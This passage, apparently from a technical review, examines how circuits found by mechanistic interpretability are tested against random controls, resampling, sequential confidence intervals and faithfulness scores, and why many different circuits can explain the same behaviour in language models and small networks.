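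Some random routes would pass the lower bar, a 40 percent reduction in CUS. Before any cut, CUS averaged 0.776 on the confirmatory splits, so a 40 percent reduction means damage of 0.31. Among random sets with three sign-bit edges and one move edge, like the chosen route, the top 5 percent did damage of at least 0.336. More than one in 20 such sets would therefore pass the 40 percent bar, before the other checks. The chosen route's reduction of 68 percent is well above this level, so the route is clearly unusual, but we could not have concluded that from the label "partial" alone.

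### A thousand random routes

Shih and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of four edges from the 32 attention edges. The median damage was 0.055 for these sets, compared with 0.532 for the chosen route. The chosen route ranked at the 99.6th percentile overall and at the 99.0th percentile among sets of the same type.

Even with a rank this high, many other sets may do more damage than the route. If 0.4 percent of all 35,960 sets do, that is about 144 sets. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about four random sets that did more damage, and the sample is consistent with a range of 40 to 370. According to one figure caption, only one random set did more damage than the route, which would lower the estimate to about 36.

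The most damaging random set did 1.022 damage, nearly twice as much as the chosen route, and the gap is far too large to be sampling noise. The random set lowered CUS from 0.776 to about −0.25, so the model went back to following the original state on most items. Someone who wanted the four edges that matter most would start with this set, then need to test it on new data with the same controls.

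Beating random sets is also weak evidence for the route, because most edges in the scan do almost nothing and nearly any set from the top of the ranking would beat most random ones. The chosen route contains the sign-bit edges in layers 22 and 23, which together do about 0.47 damage by the earlier estimate. Only 435 of the 35,960 sets (1.2 percent) contain both, so much of the route's high rank may come from that pair. Comparing the route with the other 434 sets would show whether its edges in layers 19 and 25 add more than any two other edges would.

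Other studies show that beating a random circuit can be easy. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a system to prune GPT-2 small down to a few hundred edges for each of several tasks. On all seven tasks the system had not seen in training, random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00. Keeping a random few percent of the edges breaks nearly every route through the network, so any working circuit will do well by comparison. Punzo and colleagues used a harder test, comparing their top 20 edges with the most damaging groups of edges ranked slightly lower.

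The number of random draws also matters. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first used one random set of heads as a control, then repeated the test with eight more. In one model, Pythia 1B, the results varied so much between draws that the original control was misleading. The paper recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

### Formal tests of whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a different group from Shih and colleagues, turned the informal criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

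- Equivalence: on a random item, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than edges from a random path added to the circuit for comparison.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from Tracr programs and four that researchers had found in trained models.

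| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence for a circuit than it seems. Both tests assume that the circuit is ideal and fail it only if the data contradict this assumption. A small sample rarely does, so a circuit passes more easily when it is tested on fewer items. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often bad circuits pass.

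Two further tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, it must beat significantly more than 90 percent of them, which means at least 96. The result depends on where the random circuits come from. In all four trained models, removing the proposed circuit did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from outside it. But the documentation circuit failed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole network and could share some of its edges. The four-edge route would easily pass a test of this kind, since it beat about 996 of 1,000 random sets.

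The tests also showed that removing about half the edges from the published circuit for years, or a fifth of those from the published circuit for names, barely changed how well each circuit matched the full model.

### Would the search choose the same circuit again?

Testing a frozen circuit on new data shows whether its effect is real, but not whether a second search would choose the same edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this by repeating searches on resampled data. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the tasks about names, years and verb agreement.

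For each task, 100 samples were drawn from the original data with replacement, so that some items appeared more than once and others not at all, and the search for a circuit was repeated on each sample. Overlap between two circuits was measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72 percent of their edges.

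Some of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the effect of cutting a typical edge varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its average. The fast gradient-based estimates varied more, often by more than their average. A search uses these noisy scores to keep or drop each edge, so small changes in scores near the cut-off can change the circuit. The choice of method also mattered. For the task about years in one Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.086.

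These figures probably exaggerate the problem for good circuits. Many of the Llama circuits were tiny and did not work well. On the names task, they had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 percent of items. When a search fails to find a working circuit, it isn't surprising that the result differs each time. Méloux and colleagues point out that the overlap score also counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core gets a low score if its outer edges vary.

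One proposed minimum for calling a circuit stable, which is tentative, is an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 across 40 runs for image classifiers, even for the least stable classes. Those runs changed the method's random seed but kept the dataset fixed, which is an easier test than resampling.

Shih and colleagues could measure stability by repeating the whole selection on each of their ten splits and counting how often it returns the same four edges. The layer-22 edge would almost certainly appear each time, but the layer-23 edge might not, because cutting it alone does so little damage.

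### Looking at the results along the way

Splitting the data does not help if researchers check the confirmatory results repeatedly and stop when the results look good. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Each additional check gives another chance for an interval to miss the true value.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. For a score between 0 and 1 and a sample of n prompts, a simple interval extends on either side of the average by

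√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the allowed chance of error, such as 0.05. To permit a check after every prompt, the method divides δ among all the possible checks, giving the nth one

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong stays below 5 percent. Giving each of K circuits a share of δ/K can likewise correct for choosing the best one. The table shows how much wider the intervals become at 400 prompts.

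| Situation | Margin on either side |
|---|---|
| One circuit, sample size fixed in advance | 0.068 |
| Best of 38 candidates | 0.096 |
| Best of all 35,960 sets of four edges | 0.133 |
| One circuit, checked after every prompt | 0.142 |

Correcting for a search through every set of four edges only doubles the margin, and it lets researchers use all their data both to choose the circuit and to test it. But they have to know how many circuits they considered, which is hard after an informal search. They don't need this count if they test the chosen circuit on fresh data.

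These simple margins are also wider than necessary when scores vary little between prompts. Asiaee uses a second method that adapts to the observed variation. On the names task in GPT-2 small, restoring 13 heads in a corrupted run recovered 97 percent of the normal behaviour on average. Confirming that the recovery was at least 90 percent took 1,875 prompts with the simple method and 102 with the adaptive one.

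The method also lets researchers sample more often the interventions that seem most likely to expose a failure, while still drawing prompts at random. Results from oversampled interventions are given less weight so that they don't bias the average. But a precise estimate can still measure the wrong thing. For example, the recovery measure counts negative results as zero to keep scores between 0 and 1, so a set of heads whose effects scatter evenly around zero will seem to recover something. As Asiaee says, the intervals cannot show that the chosen score captures the mechanism.

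### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

The choice of score can be a bigger problem than the sample. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness correctly ranks two circuits with the same number of edges. They measured faithfulness on 100 validation prompts by comparing the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the task about years, how often it gave a valid answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness does worse on this second measure.

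They compared the circuits that four automated search methods found for four tasks in pretrained language models. For the comparison, they replaced everything outside each circuit with signals from other prompts.

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP (gradients) | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG (gradients averaged along a path) | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
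| ACDC (backward pruning) | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP (a learned mask) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small enough that chance probably explains many of these reversals, since 1 or 2 percentage points on 100 test prompts is only one or two answers. The two measures can also disagree for a harmless reason, because a slight change in the probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied, while a larger change elsewhere does not change the answer.

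Chance cannot explain the results with zero ablation. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues made pairs of circuits by swapping some edges of a known circuit for others. When they set signals outside the circuit to zero, selecting by faithfulness gave the worse circuit in 53.4 percent of pairs on the task about years, with an average loss of 25.5 points. When they replaced those signals with ones from other prompts, this happened in only 4.4 percent of pairs, with an average loss of 1.2 points.

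Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the replacement signals. Components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and replacing that input may disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and, for each pair, tried restoring up to 50 combinations of the original signals outside both circuits. They then checked the successful combinations on new prompts. For 96 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. Because the search made so many attempts per pair, the strength of this evidence depends on how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking.

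The winner's curse also appears in this experiment. When they restored only about 5 percent of the eligible groups of signals, they found corrections for 72 pairs on the validation prompts, but only 60 of those corrections worked on new prompts. When they restored 80 percent, all 92 corrections they found also worked on new prompts.

Shih and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they chose and tested their edges with the same behavioural score. Researchers who search by faithfulness could choose the final circuit by how well each candidate reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. Those prompts would then be selection data, so the researchers would need another set to measure the chosen circuit.

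## Whether there is one circuit to find

More than one circuit can pass every test on new data. In the dihedral task, ablating one random set of four edges did nearly twice as much damage as ablating the route that Shih and colleagues had confirmed. What we can learn about a network from a circuit therefore depends on how many other circuits would pass the same tests, and on how they differ from it.

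### How one network can have many minimal circuits

Suppose a network does a task in two steps. Component A or B alone can do the first step, and C or D alone can do the second. The circuits AC, AD, BC and BD can then each do the whole task. All four are minimal, because each stops working if it loses either component, and AC and BD share no components.

Each added gate doubles the number of minimal circuits, so ten gates give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Two circuits picked at random agree at five gates on average. In that case, they share 5 of the 15 branches that appear in either one. If 20 circuits are picked at random, the chance that they all contain the same branch of a given gate is 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 500,000.

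ABCD is the only circuit that contains every route and nothing else. It is also the smallest circuit that meets Wang and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires a circuit to respond as the full network does when researchers remove the same parts from both. Finding several minimal circuits therefore doesn't show that the network has several complete ones.

### Circuits with few edges in common

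In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report this kind of variety in GPT-2 small. They train a mask that selects edges, set all the remaining edges to zero, and repeat the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. On the names task this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5 to 11 percent. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a behaviour has no single privileged circuit.

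The overlap depends on the search method. Without the penalty, two circuits for the names task overlapped by 18.5 percent. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, and even the penalized circuits share twice that many. Their components overlap by 64 percent.

How much the circuits overlap also depends on the goal of the search. With Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 percent when the search rewarded only the right answer. The overlap rose to 34.0 percent when the circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. More circuits can meet the looser goal because there are more ways to rank two names correctly than to reproduce the whole output.

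The two low-overlap circuits also don't behave like the branches of an OR gate, where either branch works without the other. Removing the first circuit lowers accuracy to 46 percent, slightly below guessing, even though the network keeps all but 96 of the second circuit's edges. Either both circuits depend on some of those 96 shared edges, or remaining edges outside the second circuit interfere with it.

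Some evidence suggests that different circuits depend on some of the same edges. Chen and colleagues collected 20 circuits with an average of 929 edges, and only 11 edges were common to all 20. With everything else set to zero, those 11 edges were enough to select the right name on more than 90 percent of prompts. All 20 circuits therefore contain the same small working circuit. The low overlap score obscures this, and Chen and colleagues take the small intersection as evidence against a common core.

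They also argue mathematically that networks should have many low-overlap circuits. Their proof treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the outputs, so a circuit's effect is a sum over its edges. If researchers record D outputs and can distinguish q levels of each, there are at most q^D distinguishable results. Let C(E,s) be the number of ways to choose s edges out of E. Two different circuits must give the same result whenever

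C(E,s) > q^D

The proof's version of GPT-2 small has 156 edges, one for each head and MLP. These edges can form at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If each prompt gives one score with ten possible levels, the guarantee holds for at most 45 prompts. It shows only that two circuits match each other. Matching the full network is a separate assumption, as is additivity, which is doubtful for a circuit that leaves out 96 percent of the edges.

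### A three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues found that three of the 11 shared edges reached 86.7 percent accuracy on their own. These three form a single path from the input through MLP 0 and head L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is a surprising head to find there because it is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of "Mary" in the intact model.

The wiring suggests an explanation. The path supplies the content that the head copies, but not the signals that determine where it attends. The head should then attend equally to all n tokens in the prompt. If it lowers a name's score by c times the attention on that name, then

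change for "John" = −2c/n

change for "Mary" = −c/n

because "John" occurs twice. "Mary" comes out ahead by c/n. On this explanation, the three edges solve the task by counting names, whereas the name movers in the intact model attend to "Mary" and copy it. A circuit can therefore be sufficient by itself while using a method that the full network may not rely on.

Chen and colleagues also cut the three edges in the otherwise intact network. Accuracy stayed at 99.8 percent or more after any single cut, and fell to about 31 percent after any two cuts or all three. A gate that needs at least two of its three senders would behave this way. They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But cutting one edge of a path already breaks it, so a second cut should do no further damage. The large drop must involve other connections of the same components, and its cause is unclear.

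When they banned all three edges, the search no longer found a circuit with more than 80 percent accuracy on the whole task, but it did find working circuits for each order of the names separately ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). Researchers could easily miss a split like this because the usual procedure, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out, averages edge scores over all examples and returns one circuit, whether or not the network processes every example the same way.

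### Different edges, same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits can have different edges and still do the same computation. The researchers found 75 circuits that continue a repeated sequence of tokens in five Pythia models, searching separately with rare and common tokens. In the largest model, pairs of circuits overlapped by 38.5 percent on average when found with tokens of similar frequency, and by 36.6 percent when found with tokens of different frequency. Changing the tokens therefore added little to the variation that came from repeating the search.

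Circuits also worked on tokens they had not been selected for, though not always equally well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens were 92.1 percent accurate on more common ones, while circuits found with more common tokens were 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. The paper attributes the gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer tokens have more edges.

The edges that appeared under all five search conditions kept only 14 percent of the circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Using the edges that appeared under at least three of the five recovered at least 99 percent of the lost accuracy. OR gates would produce this pattern. If each search keeps one branch of a two-way gate at random, the chance that all five keep the same branch is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so the edges common to all five searches would miss most gates. But one of the two branches must appear in at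 least three searches, so the larger set would include one branch of every gate.

The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue told the model to copy a token from the prompt, and another to recall an answer from a memorized table. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 percent, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

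This check works for the two rules because they give different answers, so a circuit for one is bound to fail on the other. The case that matters most here is two different routes to the same answer, which would pass every transfer test, just as A and B do in an OR gate. Successful transfer shows that two circuits have the same function, but they could still compute it differently.

The identity of the shared heads is better evidence for one mechanism. In every model above 70 million parameters, heads that attend from the final position to the token to be copied were concentrated among the edges common to all conditions, and in the largest model all 25 of these heads were among those edges.

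The two papers therefore disagree more about what counts as a different mechanism than about the facts. If the branches of an OR gate are two heads that both attend to "Mary" and copy her name, it is reasonable to call them one mechanism with a spare copy. If one branch copies "Mary" and the other counts names, the network has two mechanisms. An overlap score cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on which edges are in each circuit, not on what information those edges carry.

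The score also depends on what researchers compare. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model and one with 75 percent of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap between the circuits' top ten attention heads was much higher, but most of that agreement disappeared when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

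When heads have tied scores, the tie-breaking rule alone can make two models appear to agree. Suppose 1,000 heads all have the same score in both models. Always taking the first ten in the list gives two identical sets, while taking ten at random from each model gives sets that share 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1 heads on average.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

All these results depend on a search that may overlook some circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by studying networks small enough to check completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

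They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. This is often ambiguous. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5, and an AND gate if "on" means above 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

An intervention test did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They then swapped the activations of those neurons and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined 159 successful ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

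Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. A circuit explanation is identifiable in the same sense if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests. Méloux and colleagues examined many networks of this kind and found none with exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

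These counts are high partly because the tests are lenient. The only requirement for a circuit was perfect accuracy, so circuits with unnecessary neurons counted separately from the smaller ones inside them. XOR also has only four inputs (apart from some added noise), so many different circuits can get them all right. The experiments show that matching outputs is not enough to identify a circuit, but not how many of these circuits would pass a demanding test of completeness.

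Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter for every purpose. Any faithful circuit is enough to predict a model's answers, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know every backup route that can produce it. A minimal circuit can be badly misleading here because it can leave some of those routes out.

They also found fewer explanations in networks that had learned several logic gates at once, at least for up to four gates. The number of circuits in a network therefore depends partly on its training, so it may be possible to train networks whose circuits are easier to identify.

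### Condensing a circuit by training

Senthil Kumar retrains an existing model so that one chosen behaviour runs through fewer edges. The method, Circuit Condensation, starts with every edge open and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the open edges by a gradient averaged along a path from the corrupted signals to the current ones.
2. Prune the lowest-ranked 30 percent by replacing their signals with those from a corrupted prompt.
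3. Heal the model by training a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. The goal is to match the original model's output probabilities through the edges that remain.
4. Accept the cut if accuracy stays within 0.05 of its starting value, both through the remaining edges and with every edge open, and if the model's predictions of other text get no more than 5 percent worse. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a cut half as large, down to 5 percent.

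The third step trains on the original model's probabilities because training on the right answers could teach the added weights a new way to do the task. In GPT-2 small, ten cuts of 30 percent reduce 2,041 edges to about 58 (2,041 × 0.7¹⁰), the median size of the final circuit for the names task.

Senthil Kumar tested the method on four tasks in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one found by the strongest existing method in the unmodified model. The circuits from the unmodified models were 8.1 times as large on average. Without the healing step, the same loop gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the reduction comes from retraining.

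| Task | Accuracy with the circuit removed | Accuracy with as many random edges removed | Edges individually necessary | Circuits with no smaller working subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.52 | 0.98 | 15% | 2 of 7 |
| Verb agreement | 0.22 | 0.62 | 4% | None small enough to test |
| Repeated sequences | 0.00 | 0.96 | 12% | 6 of 6 |
| Python documentation | 0.00 | 0.97 | 3% | 3 of 6 |

Here an edge counts as necessary if cutting it alone lowers accuracy by at least 0.05. Even by this lenient standard, the median share of necessary edges in unmodified circuits of matching accuracy was 0 percent. Most edges in the condensed circuits were not individually necessary either, except in circuits of eight edges or fewer, where the median share of necessary edges was 100 percent.

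The last column comes from exhaustive tests, which were practical only for the 19 circuits with 13 edges or fewer. Eleven of these were exactly minimal. Seven could lose one to three edges and still work, and the remaining one, with 12 edges, contained a working circuit of three edges. Judging by the reported sizes, 17 of the 19 come from the two Gemma models, so there is little evidence about whether circuits in the other models are exactly minimal.

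Exact minimality also doesn't mean the circuit is unique. Circuit AC in the earlier example is exactly minimal, and testing all its subsets would never reveal BD. The result also seems to depend on the procedure. When Senthil Kumar trained the added weights and the choice of edges together, without the loop, this failed to produce a valid circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, but for the names task in GPT-2 small it found one with 5 edges instead of 58.

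Small circuits also make it practical to test every pair of edges. Senthil Kumar did this in 48 runs and found interacting pairs in every circuit. In 87 percent of the pairs with strong effects, cutting both edges did less damage than the sum of the damage from cutting each one alone. This suggests that the parts depend on each other or that the damage reaches a ceiling, rather than that there are spare routes, which pruning tends to remove.

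### Training sparse models from the start

Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero throughout training, so each neuron has only a few connections. Condensation simplifies one behaviour that the researcher chooses in advance, while weight sparsity affects everything the model learns. Weight sparsity also has greater drawbacks, since sparser models are less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Condensed models keep most of their ability, though their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by a median of 9 percent on new text.

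A weight-sparse model has no earlier version, so its circuit can't misrepresent one. But we don't know whether ordinary models do the same task in the same way. Sheng and Fu found little overlap between the connections of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one. This gives no reason to assume that the two kinds of model work the same way, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Does the retrained model still explain the original?

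An obvious objection to condensation is that retraining may change the mechanism that researchers wanted to understand. Senthil Kumar replies that the condensed circuit gives the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 percent of test items, and that it uses edges that ranked highly before retraining. The circuit found by searching the original model with the usual method contained a median of 100 percent of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with the 8 percent expected by chance.

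Neither finding shows that the circuit uses the same mechanism as the original model. The healing step trains the circuit to match the original outputs, so agreement on new items of the same kind shows that this training worked. A different mechanism could match those outputs just as well. The pruning also produces some of the overlap, because its first round removes the edges that rank lowest in the original model. Senthil Kumar accepts that edges can stay in place while their computation changes.

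To test the mechanism directly on the names task in GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar swapped the signal from the S-inhibition heads that steers the name movers. Under Wang and colleagues' account, this should flip the answer. It did so in 93.0 percent of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5 percent in the unmodified model.

The condensed circuit therefore follows the published account more closely than the original model does. The difference could arise because spare routes in the original keep supplying the old answer after the swap. The condensed circuit also leaves out three of the eight backup name movers. Both results suggest that condensation keeps a main route and discards some of the redundancy.

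The reply is convincing about where to look in the original model, but much less convincing about how many routes that model has. Researchers could treat the condensed circuit's edges as candidates and cut them in the unmodified model, using equally large sets of other high-ranking edges as controls. If the behaviour persisted after the candidate edges were cut, the original model would have routes that condensation had removed.
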